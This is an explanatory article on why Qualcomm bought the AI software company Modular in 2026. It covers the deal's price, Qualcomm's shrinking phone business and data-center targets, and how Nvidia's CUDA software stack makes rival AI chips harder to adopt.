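# Why Qualcomm bought Modular in 2026

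## What is Modular, and on what terms did Qualcomm buy it?

Modular is a California software company whose products run AI models on chips from different makers. Chris Lattner and Tim Davis founded it in 2022. On June 24, 2026, Qualcomm, the San Diego company best known for the chips inside smartphones, agreed to buy it for stock then worth about $3.9 billion, and the purchase closed five weeks later. Qualcomm bought Modular mainly because it wanted more developers, device makers, cloud providers and model creators to use its chips, and because it needed software for the data-center chips it was about to launch. That software would be an alternative to the software of Nvidia, the dominant maker of AI chips.

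Qualcomm designs chips and has contractors such as Taiwan's TSMC make them. It also licenses patents, mostly to phone makers. Since Cristiano Amon became CEO in 2021, the company has moved into cars, smart-home devices and wearables, and it is now trying to enter the data-center market, according to Fortune (2026). Phones still bring in most of its revenue. In the quarter that ended on June 28, 2026, handset chips accounted for $5.1 billion of the company's $9.9 billion in revenue, according to its quarterly report, *Form 10-Q* (2026). Patent licensing, mainly royalties on phones, added $1.3 billion. Cars brought in $1.6 billion, and a group that ranges from PCs to factory equipment brought in $1.8 billion. Qualcomm does not yet report its data-center business separately, but combines it with other small units, including one for government work. Together they took in $165 million.

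### Models, chips and the code between them

A modern AI model consists mostly of a very large set of numbers called weights. Developers train the model by running enormous amounts of text or images through it and adjusting the weights until the output is good. Inference is running the finished model, which happens each time somebody uses it. A language model reads and writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It normally writes one token at a time, with a full pass through the model for each, so an answer of 500 tokens takes about 500 passes. Whoever runs the model pays for the chips and electricity they require.

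Most of the arithmetic in a pass is matrix multiplication. Multiplying a list of 4,096 numbers by a 4,096 × 4,096 grid of weights takes about 16.8 million multiplications and about as many additions, and a large model does something like this hundreds of times for each token. The multiplications don't depend on one another, so a chip that does thousands at once finishes much sooner than one that does a few at a time.

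That is why the kind of chip matters. A CPU (central processing unit) is a computer's general-purpose processor; it can run any program but has relatively few cores. A GPU (graphics processing unit) has thousands of simpler arithmetic units working in parallel. Engineers designed it to draw images, and it turned out to suit AI. An NPU (neural processing unit) does little besides the arithmetic of AI models and uses little power, so phones and laptops often have one. An ASIC (application-specific integrated circuit) is a custom chip that a company designs for one job. Google's TPU (Tensor Processing Unit) is a well-known example in AI. An "accelerator" is any chip that does AI arithmetic faster or with less power than a CPU.

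Some of these chips sit in data centers, which are warehouses full of servers. The largest data center operators, such as Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta, are called hyperscalers. Other chips sit at the "edge", meaning on or near the user's device, such as in a phone, car, robot or factory machine. The power available differs enormously between the two settings. At the June 24 investor day, Amon said the company's range runs from under 2 milliwatts to about 200 kilowatts, a factor of a hundred million (Qualcomm, 2026).

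A model runs on a chip through small programs called kernels, each of which carries out one operation, such as the matrix multiplication above. The whole grid of weights usually won't fit in the chip's fastest memory, so the kernel cuts it into blocks, fetches one, multiplies, adds the result to a running total and fetches the next. The best block size depends on how much fast memory the chip has and how its arithmetic units are laid out. A kernel tuned for one chip may therefore run very slowly on another, or not run at all. A compiler translates the code that programmers write into instructions for a particular chip, and a good one can make some of these tuning choices automatically.

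### Modular and its founders

Each new chip design therefore requires a good deal of software work, and Modular's business is to reduce it. Moving a model from one maker's chip to another's has historically required extensive code changes, according to SiliconANGLE's *Qualcomm shares jump 14% on Modular acquisition, guidance upgrade* (2026), and Modular's platform automates them. The platform also includes several hundred ready-made models for customers who don't need their own. The company has three main products. Mojo is a programming language for writing fast code, including kernels, for several kinds of chip. MAX runs AI models and serves them to users. Modular Cloud is a service that runs models across many machines and kinds of chip.

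Modular was tiny for a company at this price. It had around 150 employees besides the two founders, as WIRED reported in *Qualcomm Buys Buzzy Chip Startup Modular for Nearly $4 Billion*. Much of its standing came from Lattner's record. He built LLVM, an open-source toolkit for making compilers, and the idea behind it explains a lot about Modular. With five programming languages and six kinds of chip, writing a separate compiler for every pair would take thirty compilers. LLVM uses a common intermediate language, so each programming language needs one translator into it and each chip needs one translator out of it, eleven in all. Supporting a seventh chip then takes one more translator instead of five more compilers.

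Lattner has spent much of the rest of his career on similar work. Ron Minsky, introducing him on the Jane Street trading firm's podcast Signals and Threads, listed Clang (a compiler for C and related languages, built on LLVM), MLIR (a framework that extends the intermediate-language idea to several levels of detail, which suits AI code), OpenCL (a standard for programming GPUs and other processors from different makers) and Swift, Apple's programming language. Lattner also worked at SiFive, a chip-design company, and briefly ran the software for Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system. At Google, both he and Davis worked on the TPU. Lattner told Qualcomm's investors that he had built the TPU's software stack. That slightly overstates his role, but the work is his most relevant experience here because a company with a new data-center chip needs a software stack for it.

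### From first contact to closing

Amon told the same audience that Qualcomm had been on "this journey with Modular for more than a year" and that Lattner and his team took a lot of convincing. He did not say whether the companies first discussed an acquisition or a looser arrangement. If his timing is right, they were in contact by June 2025, before Modular raised another $250 million from investors that September in its last funding round. Modular would then have been talking to Qualcomm for at least some months while raising money to stay independent.

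In the Qualcomm transcript, Lattner said he agreed because Qualcomm's team saw the opportunity in AI, had the ambition to do something large, and had already made the investments it needed. He compared the moment to the period before Apple took off, when outsiders doubted a company that had already done its groundwork. He was speaking to shareholders on the day of the deal, which may have made his account more favorable.

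News of the talks broke on the evening of June 22, US time. Bloomberg Law's *Qualcomm Is Said to Near Deal for AI Software Firm Modular* (2026) cited people familiar with the matter, who put the price at about $4 billion and thought the deal might be announced within weeks. The announcement came on June 24, the day of the investor meeting. Qualcomm expected to close the deal in the second half of 2026, subject to regulatory approvals. According to its quarterly filing, the deal closed on July 28, and Qualcomm announced the closing the next day with its quarterly results.

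In that announcement, Qualcomm (2026) named Lattner Executive Vice President of Advanced AI Software and Platforms. Mojo, MAX and Modular Cloud continue as products and brands, and Qualcomm promised to invest more in them. WIRED had reported in June that Modular would remain a standalone entity "for the foreseeable future", with its headquarters in Los Altos. By September 17, when Modular announced version 26.6 of its platform, it had made the Mojo compiler open source, and with Mojo 1.1 it began accepting outside contributions to the compiler.

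### The price

Qualcomm's June press release has no price in it. Separately, the company said that it expected to issue up to 19.2 million of its own shares. To turn that into dollars one needs a share price, and the usual figure of $3.92 billion rests on the close of June 23, about $204:

19.2 million × $204 ≈ $3.92 billion

SiliconANGLE calls this the last "unaffected" closing price. It came before the announcement but after the leak of the previous evening. Qualcomm's shares fell 8% on June 23, according to finanzen.at's *QUALCOMM Aktie*, so they had closed at about $222 the day before. At that price, the 19.2 million shares would have been worth about $4.26 billion. It is hard to know whether the leak contributed to the fall.

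Modular had raised $380 million before Qualcomm's offer. *Modular*, a profile by Sacra, a firm that tracks private companies, lists three rounds: $30 million in June 2022, $100 million in August 2023 at a valuation of roughly $600 million, and $250 million in September 2025 at a valuation of $1.6 billion. Nine months after the last round, Qualcomm offered about 2.4 times that valuation, or around $26 million per employee.

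The deal had shrunk by the day it closed. Qualcomm valued Modular at about $3.1 billion in its 10-Q and paid mainly with 18 million shares, which implies a share price of roughly $172.

| | Announcement, June 24 | Closing, July 28 |
|---|---|---|
| Qualcomm shares | up to 19.2 million | 18 million |
| Price per share | about $204 | about $172 |
| Value | about $3.92 billion | about $3.1 billion |
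| Multiple of the September 2025 valuation | about 2.4 | about 1.9 |

The lower share price accounts for roughly $570 million of the $820 million difference, and the smaller number of shares accounts for the other $250 million. So "nearly $4 billion" is a fair description of what Qualcomm offered, but $3.1 billion is the better figure for what it paid.

Qualcomm's stock rose 14% in after-hours trading on June 24, but that is weak evidence of whether Modular's price was sensible. On the same day, Qualcomm announced a deal to supply CPUs to Meta and raised its target for non-handset revenue in fiscal 2029 from $22 billion to $40 billion. Either announcement could easily have affected the stock more than a purchase of this size.

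Paying in stock saved Qualcomm cash but slightly reduced its existing shareholders' stake. The company had 1,050 million shares outstanding on July 27, the day before closing, so the new shares added about 1.7%. Qualcomm's annual report, *Form 10-K* (2026), lists 1,070 million shares outstanding on November 2. In the nine months to June 28, Qualcomm had spent $6.8 billion buying back 42 million shares, and the Modular deal added back a little over 40% of that number.

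Part of the payment is compensation for employees and executives. WIRED reported that the June price included $300 million for Modular's employees. Qualcomm disclosed in its 10-Q that 4 million of the 18 million shares, worth about $700 million or more than a fifth of the whole payment, went to "certain executives" on condition that they stay for four years. It is unclear whether this sum overlaps with the $300 million. Qualcomm will record part of the $700 million as compensation expense and the rest as part of the purchase price, but it did not say in July how large each part would be.

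Qualcomm also did not divide the purchase price among the things it had bought. In an acquisition, the buyer first assigns a fair value to what it can identify, such as finished technology, and subtracts the debts it takes on. Goodwill is the amount by which the price exceeds that net value. The split affects future profits because the buyer writes technology down over its useful life and charges pay against profit as employees earn it, but writes goodwill down only if the acquisition does badly. The Modular deal closed a month after the quarter ended, and Qualcomm wrote that it was "not practicable" to give even a preliminary division at that point.

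Qualcomm's other recent purchases are a rough guide to how much of Modular's price might be goodwill. In December 2025 Qualcomm bought Alphawave, which makes high-speed connections for data centers, for $2.3 billion. It assigned $239 million to finished technology, $107 million to research in progress and $2.2 billion to goodwill, which it attributed mainly to Alphawave's workforce. These amounts add up to more than the price because Alphawave also came with debts. Qualcomm paid $1.1 billion in total for seven smaller companies, of which $737 million was goodwill. Goodwill thus made up between two-thirds and nearly all of the price in these purchases. The share could be lower for Modular, since customers were already using its products. But Modular had 150 people, and $700 million of stock carried a four-year condition, so Qualcomm very likely saw the purchase largely as hiring a team.

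### The reasons Qualcomm gave

In the press release of June 24, Qualcomm (2026) listed three reasons for the purchase, in rather dense language.

One of Qualcomm's goals is to get more people to choose its AI chips. It expects Modular's platform and "the world-class team behind it" to more quickly bring in developers, cloud providers, companies that create AI models, and device makers, both those that sell under their own brand (OEMs) and those that design and build devices for others to sell (ODMs).

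Another is portability. Qualcomm wants to offer what it calls a "silicon-agnostic compute layer", meaning software that runs the same model on different kinds of chip, its own or a competitor's, from small devices to data centers. Customers could then mix chips from several makers in one system, known as heterogeneous computing. Qualcomm also expects them to get more work out of each watt. It says performance per watt drives the cost of inference, and that cost determines which AI services can grow.

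The release never mentions Nvidia. In CNBC's *Qualcomm CEO Cristiano Amon* (2026), an interview from the same day, Kristina Partsinevelos asked whether Modular was the answer to Nvidia's "moat" in CUDA, its programming platform with the libraries and tools built on it. Amon replied that the industry "wants an alternative that is open" and available to every hardware provider, and that Modular is that alternative. He spoke of a possible "Android type moment", after the operating system that many competing phone makers share. He went further with investors and raised the possibility of a Linux moment, after the free operating system that runs most of the world's servers.

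The remaining reason is that Qualcomm expects Modular to enlarge its data center business and to give new Qualcomm chips their best performance from "day zero", the day they become available. If a chip arrives before anyone has written good kernels for it, early buyers pay for speed they can't use. Qualcomm had reason to worry about this in June 2026 because it planned to launch its next AI accelerator in 2027 and a server CPU in the middle of 2028.

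## Why is Qualcomm moving from phone chips into data centers?

Qualcomm's phone chip business is shrinking. Apple, which accounts for about 30% of Qualcomm's handset chip revenue, is switching to chips it designs itself, and a worldwide memory shortage is hurting sales of Android phones. Demand for AI data centers is so strong that it is the main cause of that shortage.

On November 4, 2026, Qualcomm reported its results for the quarter that ended on September 27. Revenue fell 8% from a year earlier to $10.3 billion, and handset chip revenue fell 26%, according to EconoTimes' *Qualcomm Handset Revenue Falls 26% in Fiscal Fourth Quarter* (2026). Revenue for the fiscal year fell 3% to $43.1 billion. The full-year figures below come from *高通第四季度营收同比下降8%，汽车业务营收增89%首破20亿美元* (2026), by the Chinese news site Ifeng (凤凰网). "Internet of Things" (IoT) is Qualcomm's name for the group of products that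 ranges from PCs to factory equipment.

| | September quarter | Change | Fiscal 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handset chips | $5.1 billion | −26% | $24.1 billion | −13% |
| Car chips | $2.0 billion | +89% | $6.0 billion | +52% |
| IoT chips | $1.9 billion | +4% | $7.1 billion | +8% |
| Patent licensing | $1.3 billion | −7% | $5.6 billion | flat |
| Whole company | $10.3 billion | −8% | $43.1 billion | −3% |

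Qualcomm's other businesses are growing, but not yet fast enough to make up for the fall in handset chip revenue. In fiscal 2026, revenue from cars and IoT together rose by about $2.6 billion, while revenue from handset chips fell by about $3.6 billion. Qualcomm forecast total revenue of $10.4 billion to $11.2 billion for the last three months of 2026. The middle of that range is about 12% below the record $12.3 billion from the same quarter a year earlier (Qualcomm, 2026).

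### Apple and the memory shortage

Apple's purchases from Qualcomm are mainly modems, the chips that connect a phone to a cellular network. Apple now designs modems too and already uses them in some phones. Qualcomm lists this as a significant risk in its annual filing and says Apple will probably rely mainly on its own modems from now on, EconoTimes reported.

Qualcomm is also losing Apple's business sooner than it had planned. It had expected a 20% share of the iPhones launching in the fall of 2026. On the July 29 earnings call, finance chief Akash Palkhiwala said the share would be "materially lower", partly because Qualcomm was short of supply, according to LSEG's transcript, *Q3 2026 Qualcomm Inc Earnings Call* (2026). Stacy Rasgon, an analyst at Bernstein, asked whether Qualcomm was "starving Apple" to send the silicon elsewhere. Palkhiwala said he wouldn't characterize it that way.

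Palkhiwala said that non-handset revenue would grow by more than 60% in fiscal 2027, enough to replace all of the previous year's revenue from Apple products. Rasgon calculated that 60% growth would be about $7.5 billion, so Qualcomm's revenue from Apple in fiscal 2026 must have been about the same. Palkhiwala called this "a fair range of estimate". He expected less than about $2 billion from Apple in fiscal 2027, so Qualcomm would lose more than $5 billion of annual revenue, or about an eighth of its total, within a year.

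Qualcomm still collects royalties from Apple. In September 2026, the two companies renewed their patent license (Mendes, 2026, *Apple and Qualcomm renew global patent licensing agreement*), which would otherwise have expired in 2027. The license covers Qualcomm's cellular patents, so Apple pays even for phones that contain Apple's own modem. Licensing also has a much higher pretax margin than the chip business, 69% compared with 26% in the June quarter.

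The memory shortage affects the rest of the phone business. Data centers are buying so much memory that prices have risen sharply for everyone else, so phone makers have cut production, run down their stocks and chosen cheaper or older Qualcomm chips. In June, Palkhiwala forecast that revenue from Android handsets would grow by about 5% a year if memory conditions stayed about the same. Five weeks later, he expected the phone market to shrink by a low-teens percentage in 2027 and put the effect on Qualcomm's Android revenue at 20%.

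Selling to data centers would give Qualcomm some protection, because the spending that squeezes its phone customers would also bring it orders. The protection would be only partial, because its data-center chips also need scarce memory and factory capacity. Amon said in June that Qualcomm had secured both for its fiscal 2027 plans. *The chips are down* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that he told analysts in November, "We don't have a demand issue; it's a supply issue." Qualcomm's shares still fell more than 6% in after-hours trading.

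Memory prices will probably come down eventually, but Qualcomm would need new customers even in a healthy phone market, because Apple is unlikely to return to Qualcomm's modems once Apple's own modems work well.

### The revenue targets

Qualcomm's old fiscal 2029 target for non-handset chip revenue, $22 billion, dated from November 2024 and covered only cars and IoT. The Qualcomm (2026) release that accompanied the June investor day divides up the new target of $40 billion:

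| | Fiscal 2026 result | Fiscal 2029 target, as of 2024 | Fiscal 2029 target, as of June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | $6.0 billion | $8 billion | $10 billion |
| IoT | $7.1 billion | $14 billion | more than $14 billion |
| Data centers | under $0.5 billion | not included | more than $15 billion |
| All non-handset chips | about $13 billion | $22 billion | $40 billion |

Data centers account for more than $15 billion of the $18 billion increase. If Qualcomm meets these targets, handsets will make up about a third of its chip revenue in fiscal 2029, down from 65% in fiscal 2026.

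The "under $0.5 billion" figure for data-center revenue is an upper limit. Phone, car and IoT chips plus licensing account for all but $0.4 billion to $0.5 billion of Qualcomm's fiscal 2026 revenue, depending on which of its two accounting measures is used, and the remainder includes other small units. Wheatley put data-center revenue at $650 million for the September quarter alone, which looks wrong because subtracting chip and licensing revenue in the same way leaves at most about $120 million for that quarter.

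Qualcomm is targeting $5 billion in data-center revenue for fiscal 2027, at least ten times the previous year's. In November it reaffirmed that target and one of more than 60% growth in total non-handset revenue. Qualcomm had last repeated its fiscal 2029 targets of $40 billion and $15 billion in July, and neither EconoTimes nor 凤凰网 mentions them in its report on the November results.

The fiscal 2027 target is the more credible of the two. By the end of July, Qualcomm had purchase orders from two hyperscalers for custom silicon (chips designed with and for one large customer) and had begun production. The fiscal 2029 target depends much more on chips that Qualcomm has yet to launch. When James Schneider of Goldman Sachs asked in June whether existing customers would be enough to reach it, Palkhiwala pointed to talks about several products and several generations of each. Amon was more open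 about the difficulty in July, when he said that many potential customers wanted to see working silicon before they decided.

### The problem with custom chips

Custom silicon is bringing Qualcomm large orders quickly, but its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of making a product, is lower than Qualcomm first suggested. At the investor day, Palkhiwala said it would be "slightly below our overall Qualcomm gross margin" (Qualcomm). In July, Rasgon asked how data centers would affect the chip unit's margins, which higher costs had already reduced. Palkhiwala replied that the unit's margin was normally 48% to 50%, and that the first data-center revenue, mostly from custom chips, would have a "significantly lower" margin and pull the unit's average down by 1.5 to 2 percentage points.

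Palkhiwala used a different benchmark each time, which makes the change look worse. The company-wide average margin is higher than the chip unit's because it includes licensing. With chip margins at 49% and licensing margins at 69% or more, the average is at least 51%. A margin "slightly below" that would be close to the chip unit's normal level, but he was now describing one well below that level.

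His July figures allow a rough estimate of how far under. Non-handset revenue should be about $21 billion in fiscal 2027, and Qualcomm expects this to be a little more than half of its chip revenue, so total chip revenue should be around $40 billion. If the drag applies to the year as a whole:

Data-center share of chip revenue: $5 billion ÷ $40 billion = 12.5%

Gap in gross margin: 1.5 to 2 points ÷ 0.125 = 12 to 16 points

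That puts the gross margin on data-center sales at about 33% to 37%.

A business like this can still be worth having. Palkhiwala said in June that custom silicon would raise Qualcomm's operating margin, which also subtracts the costs of research, sales and administration. Qualcomm's operating expenses have been about 23% of revenue. At a gross margin of 35%, custom chips would need operating expenses below roughly 9% of revenue to beat the chip unit's recent pretax margin of 26%. This is possible when the customer supplies the specifications and orders in the billions, because Qualcomm then has much less to design and almost nothing to market.

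Designing custom chips for hyperscalers gives Qualcomm weak bargaining power. A hyperscaler that commissions a chip knows what it wants and can ask another design company to bid for the next generation, while Qualcomm can't sell the chip to anyone else. Qualcomm can offer its own accelerator to many buyers and price it according to what it saves them in electricity and memory. If Qualcomm sells a complete system with software, the buyer is paying for a model that runs at a certain cost per token and can't haggle as easily over each component. An extra copy of the software also costs almost nothing to make.

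Lattner made a similar argument to investors, saying that Modular would help turn Qualcomm's AI chip business into a far more valuable one that sells "full it-just-works solutions". This would be a reason to want a company like Modular even if Nvidia had no software advantage. It is less clear how much of the extra profit Qualcomm would collect. Amon's promise to keep Modular's platform open limits what Qualcomm can charge for it, so most of the return may have to come from selling more chips. Qualcomm may also earn little on the memory and other parts of complete systems that it has to buy from suppliers.

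Meanwhile, Qualcomm is raising prices to repair the margins on its existing chips. *Qualcomm's profit slid as higher costs squeezed margins* (Tolomia, 2026) reports that double-digit increases began on September 1. In July, Palkhiwala expected the benefit to appear over the next couple of quarters. By November, Qualcomm expected the full effect in the second half of fiscal 2027, which starts in late March.

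### Earlier attempts and Alphawave

Qualcomm has tried to enter data centers before. In late 2017 it launched Centriq, a server processor with up to 48 cores, to compete with Intel. Centriq used the Arm instruction set, the basic commands that nearly all phone chips run, but most server software at the time was built for Intel's x86, so customers had to adapt and retest their software before switching. Qualcomm largely abandoned the project in 2018, while cutting costs after a hostile takeover bid from its rival Broadcom.

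In 2019 Qualcomm announced the AI 100, an accelerator for inference. Amon has since told investors that the chip's purpose was to learn how Qualcomm's software needed to mature, and that the company can now get new models running on its accelerators within 24 hours. His account of the chip's purpose is rather generous, since Qualcomm launched it to win data-center customers. Still, supporting the chip for several years must have taught Qualcomm's engineers a good deal about the software.

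Qualcomm made a much larger commitment in December 2025, when it bought Alphawave. A big model often needs many chips that constantly exchange data, so a slow connection leaves expensive processors idle. Alphawave's products carry this data over distances from a few millimeters inside a package to kilometers between buildings. The purchase gave Qualcomm its first data-center revenue of fiscal 2026 and some existing custom-chip projects. It also brought in Tony Pialis, Alphawave's founder and CEO, who now runs Qualcomm's data-center division.

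Pialis told investors that memory, software and connectivity are the three bottlenecks in AI data centers. Qualcomm was already designing its own solution for memory, and it bought Alphawave for connectivity and Modular for software. Palkhiwala said that Qualcomm had made 35 acquisitions in five years, and that it asked how each one could "accelerate something that I'm planning to do anyways". He gave Alphawave and Modular as examples. By this account, Qualcomm had already decided to enter data centers and bought Modular to do so faster.

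### Is Qualcomm too late?

Nvidia and others have been selling AI chips to data centers for years, and Amon himself raised the objection at the investor day that Qualcomm was entering the market late. "It is never too late for Qualcomm," he said. He argued that the market moves so fast that a company with better technology can always find room. He also pointed to Qualcomm's manufacturing scale and its record of building relationships in industries where it was new.

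Cars are Amon's best evidence. Qualcomm entered the market for dashboard computers in 2016, and its car business now brings in $6 billion a year. But that took a decade, and Qualcomm wants data centers to go from almost nothing to $15 billion in three years. Data center orders can be much larger, and Pialis said "a few gigawatts" of equipment would be enough to reach the target. Centriq is the obvious counterexample, and it's unclear from Amon's argument whether the new venture will turn out like Centriq or like the car business.

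The size and direction of the market are a better argument for the move. AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, use models far more than chatbots do. Pialis said that one request to an agent can set off 50 to 100 times as many inference requests. If running models becomes the main expense, buyers have more reason to try a newcomer whose chips use less power. Qualcomm also doesn't need to overtake Nvidia. It estimates that the market open to its data-center products is worth $1 trillion, and it is aiming for a share of just over 5% in five to seven years. The $15 billion target would be 1.5% of that market.

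To win even a small share, Qualcomm needs customers who can run their models on its chips without months of extra work. Joshua Buchalter, an analyst at TD Cowen, asked Amon about this at the investor day, noting that software had held back other companies trying to enter the market. Amon said Qualcomm would keep supporting the inference tools everybody uses, but with Modular it wanted "to do something much better".

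## How does Nvidia's software make rival chips harder to sell?

Companies that use Nvidia's chips have spent years writing and tuning software for them, and some of that software won't run on other chips without extra work. A rival's chip therefore has to save its buyers enough money to cover the cost of switching. Most of that software depends on CUDA, which Nvidia launched in 2006 for writing general-purpose programs for GPUs. Nvidia has since expanded CUDA to include nearly all the software between an AI model and the chip.

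Lattner described this system in "Democratizing AI Compute", a series of essays he published on Modular's website in 2025. He knows the subject unusually well, but he was selling an alternative to CUDA when he wrote them, so the essays are more reliable on how CUDA works than on why everyone else failed to replace it.

### The layers of CUDA

CUDA's programming language extends C++. To add two lists of a million numbers, a programmer writes a kernel that adds a single pair, and the GPU runs it in a million threads, one for each pair. Nvidia's compiler translates the kernel into PTX, the lowest-level language that Nvidia supports for programming its GPUs. The driver, which links the CPU to the GPU, reserves memory, copies the numbers across and starts the kernel, as Lattner explained in *Democratizing AI Compute, Part 2* (2025).

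Code written directly in PTX, Nvidia's own language, ties a company to Nvidia at least as tightly as ordinary CUDA code does. The Chinese AI company DeepSeek wrote some of its code this way, and in early 2025 many people mistook the news that it had "bypassed" CUDA for a sign that Nvidia's hold was weakening.

Most developers never write a matrix multiplication themselves. They use Nvidia's libraries, such as cuBLAS for linear algebra and cuDNN (2014) for common neural network operations. These libraries are especially valuable when a new generation of chips comes out. According to Lattner, old kernels usually still work on the new chips but often run far below the chips' top speed. Nvidia's engineers rewrite the libraries for each generation, so customers who rely on them get most of the benefit of the new chips by installing an update. Customers with their own kernels have to rewrite them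 to get the same benefit, even if they stay with Nvidia, so a new generation is a good time for them to consider a rival.

Nvidia also supplies NCCL, a library that passes data between chips. Serving software such as TensorRT-LLM sits above NCCL, optimizes a trained language model for Nvidia's GPUs and runs it for many users. Nvidia's debugging tools help programmers find errors and slow kernels. Thousands of engineers already know how to use this software, and a company that switches to a rival's chips loses some of the value of that experience.

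| Layer | What it does | What a customer redoes on another maker's chip |
|---|---|---|
| Language | Lets programmers write kernels | Rewrites or converts its own kernels |
| Compiler and driver | Translate the code, manage memory and start kernels | Fixes code that relies on details of Nvidia's chips |
| Tuned libraries | Supply fast kernels for common operations | Changes libraries, fills gaps and checks the results |
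| Communication | Moves data between chips | Works out again how to divide a large model |
| Serving software | Runs the model for many users | Little, if the same software supports both chips |
| Debugging tools | Find errors and wasted time | Learns new tools and rebuilds its monitoring |
| Engineers | Know how to get speed out of the chip | Retrains its staff or hires new people |

The amount of work depends on how many of these layers the customer's own code touches. A company that runs a popular open model with standard serving software may have almost nothing to rewrite, while an AI lab with hundreds of its own kernels may need a whole team to rewrite them.

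A rival chipmaker has a harder job than its customers, because it has to supply good versions of all the software layers. A new CPU can run a huge amount of existing software once LLVM supports it. Lattner argued in *Why do HW companies struggle to build AI software?* (2025) that AI chips have no equivalent. New models and techniques appear constantly, and researchers usually write and tune code for Nvidia's chips first because those are the chips they have. Customers already want a newer model by the time a rival has caught up with the previous one.

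Lattner also blamed the chipmakers, writing that they treat software as overhead and let big customers pull their programmers into one-off projects. He listed Qualcomm among the large companies whose divided software teams had too many codebases to maintain. His warning about big customers applies to Qualcomm's data-center business, which will depend at first on custom chips for two hyperscalers.

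### When switching pays

Suppose that a company would have to spend $10 million a year on engineers to move its software to a rival's chips and keep it working there, and that the rival's chips do the same work for 20% less. These numbers are only illustrative. The company breaks even when the saving equals the cost of the engineers:

$10 million ÷ 0.20 = $50 million of yearly spending on chips

| Yearly spending on Nvidia's chips | Saving at 20% | Cost of porting | Net result |
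|---|---|---|---|
| $5 million | $1 million | $10 million | −$9 million |
| $50 million | $10 million | $10 million | 0 |
| $1 billion | $200 million | $10 million | +$190 million |

A larger company probably has more models to port, so its engineers would cost more than $10 million. But porting a model takes about the same work whether it will run on a hundred chips or a hundred thousand, so hyperscalers can afford to switch or even design their own chips, while a smaller buyer may lose money by switching to a clearly cheaper rival chip.

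Nvidia can also respond by cutting its price. In this example, a 10% discount would reduce the rival's advantage from 20% of the original bill to 10% and double the break-even point to $100 million. The calculation also leaves out the months when the company is paying for the porting but has yet to save anything.

Deepgram, a speech-recognition company, recently moved some of its work to Trainium2, an AI chip that Amazon designs for its own data centers. Porting and tuning took several months. According to EconoTimes' *Amazon Plans TorchNeuron Beta to Bring PyTorch to Trainium Chips* (2026), Amazon and Deepgram said the tuned system handled 11% to 70% more audio per dollar than Deepgram's previous options, on work that didn't need an immediate answer. Those gains would cut the cost of each hour of audio by 10% to 41%. If porting cost $10 million a year, a customer would break even only if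 it had been spending about $24 million to $101 million a year on that computing before the switch. Deepgram probably paid much less than $10 million a year for its port, since a speech company runs a fairly narrow set of models. Both companies had a reason to publicize a success, and a customer whose port had failed would be unlikely to publish a case study.

The same arithmetic gives a rough idea of what portable software could be worth to Qualcomm. If Modular's platform cut the porting cost in the first example from $10 million to $2 million, the break-even point would fall from $50 million to $10 million, and many more companies could consider Qualcomm's chips.

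Many small customers don't have to make this calculation because they rent a model over the internet and pay by the token, without knowing or caring which chip runs it. The provider does the porting once for all of them. A rival chipmaker can therefore reach thousands of small users by convincing a few providers, though those providers are large enough to bargain hard.

### Why inference is easier to move than training

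Training demands much more of the software. At each step, the chips run the model forward and then work backward to calculate how every weight should change, so most operations need extra code for the backward pass. Thousands of chips may have to exchange results after each step, and one slow or faulty chip can hold up the rest. A run can last weeks, and a small numerical error early in the run may spoil it. Researchers also keep changing the code, which makes good debugging tools especially valuable.

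In inference, the weights stay fixed and the model only runs forward. A copy of the model often fits on a handful of chips, and each copy can work independently. A company can send 1% of its requests to a new chip, compare the answers and the cost, and switch back if it doesn't like the result. It can also keep training on Nvidia's chips, because any chip with enough memory and the right kernels can run the trained model.

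Open-source software makes the move easier still. Most developers write their models in PyTorch, a toolkit that Meta created in 2016, and PyTorch calls the right kernels for the chip. By some accounts, developers use it for more than 85% of AI applications (Wheatley, 2026, *Google unveils TorchTPU in a push to break Nvidia's stranglehold*). For a long time PyTorch strengthened Nvidia's position, because Meta built it around Nvidia's GPUs. The usual command for moving a model onto an accelerator even contains "cuda". But the code that describes a model is mostly independent of the chip, so another chipmaker can supply its own kernels.

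Triton, a Python-based language that OpenAI released in 2021, does something similar for people who write kernels. (Nvidia has a separate serving product with the same name.) The programmer describes operations on blocks of numbers, and the compiler decides how to divide the work among threads. The compiler supports both Nvidia's and AMD's GPUs. Amon told investors that Qualcomm had been supporting Triton as well as ExecuTorch, the version of PyTorch for phones and other edge devices.

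Many companies serve models with vLLM, an open-source program that groups requests from different users and manages the chip's memory. vLLM can run PyTorch models on Google's TPUs without changes to the model code, and its interface stays the same, so an application that sends requests to vLLM needs little or no change when the company replaces the chips. SGLang, a competing program, also runs on TPUs. LMSYS (2026) reported that SGLang was running on hundreds of thousands of GPUs and producing trillions of tokens a day, so its support for another chip can reach many users.

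Google's TPUs are the best evidence that customers can do without CUDA. Google has used them for years for both training and inference, and it rents them to other companies. But Google paid for its own compiler, XLA, and helped developers adopt JAX, an alternative to PyTorch that works well with XLA. TPUs show that a company with Google's resources can overcome even the training lock-in, though most of Qualcomm's customers will have less money and fewer engineers.

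### TPUs, Trainium and AMD's GPUs in 2026

Until recently, TPUs were awkward to use with PyTorch. Google's first PyTorch software for TPUs, in 2020, required developers to change their code, compiled code slowly and couldn't run operations one at a time, as PyTorch normally does. In mid-2025 Google began work on a replacement called TorchTPU, with help from Meta. It announced the project in April 2026 and made it open source on October 20.

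Simpson (2026) reported in *Introducing TorchTPU* that some of Google Cloud's largest customers were already using TorchTPU in production for both training and inference. Developers can often move a model by changing "cuda" to "tpu" in the code. The TorchTPU team checked that this works for the 5,000 most downloaded models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models. Running those models required support for about 450 basic operations. PyTorch has thousands of operations, but it builds many of them from simpler ones, so a new chip doesn't need a separate kernel for each one.

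Simpson acknowledged that the one-word change won't make a model run at a TPU's best speed, since developers may have chosen the model's matrix sizes and how to split it among chips with GPUs in mind. For example, if a chip multiplies blocks 256 numbers wide, a matrix 300 wide takes two blocks and leaves 41% of the capacity unused. The fastest kernels are also still specific to the TPU, according to SemiAnalysis' *AI inference glossary*, although vLLM and SGLang can now reuse much more of the code above them.

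Amazon released a similar product, TorchNeuron, for its Trainium chips in the same week. Reuters' *Amazon Says Its AI Chips Will Work With Popular Coding Language* (2026) reported Amazon's claim that developers need only "a single configuration change". According to EconoTimes, this holds for compatible code, but the first public version lacks some PyTorch operations and doesn't support inputs of varying size. Users' prompts vary in length, so serving software would have to pad them or sort them into fixed sizes.

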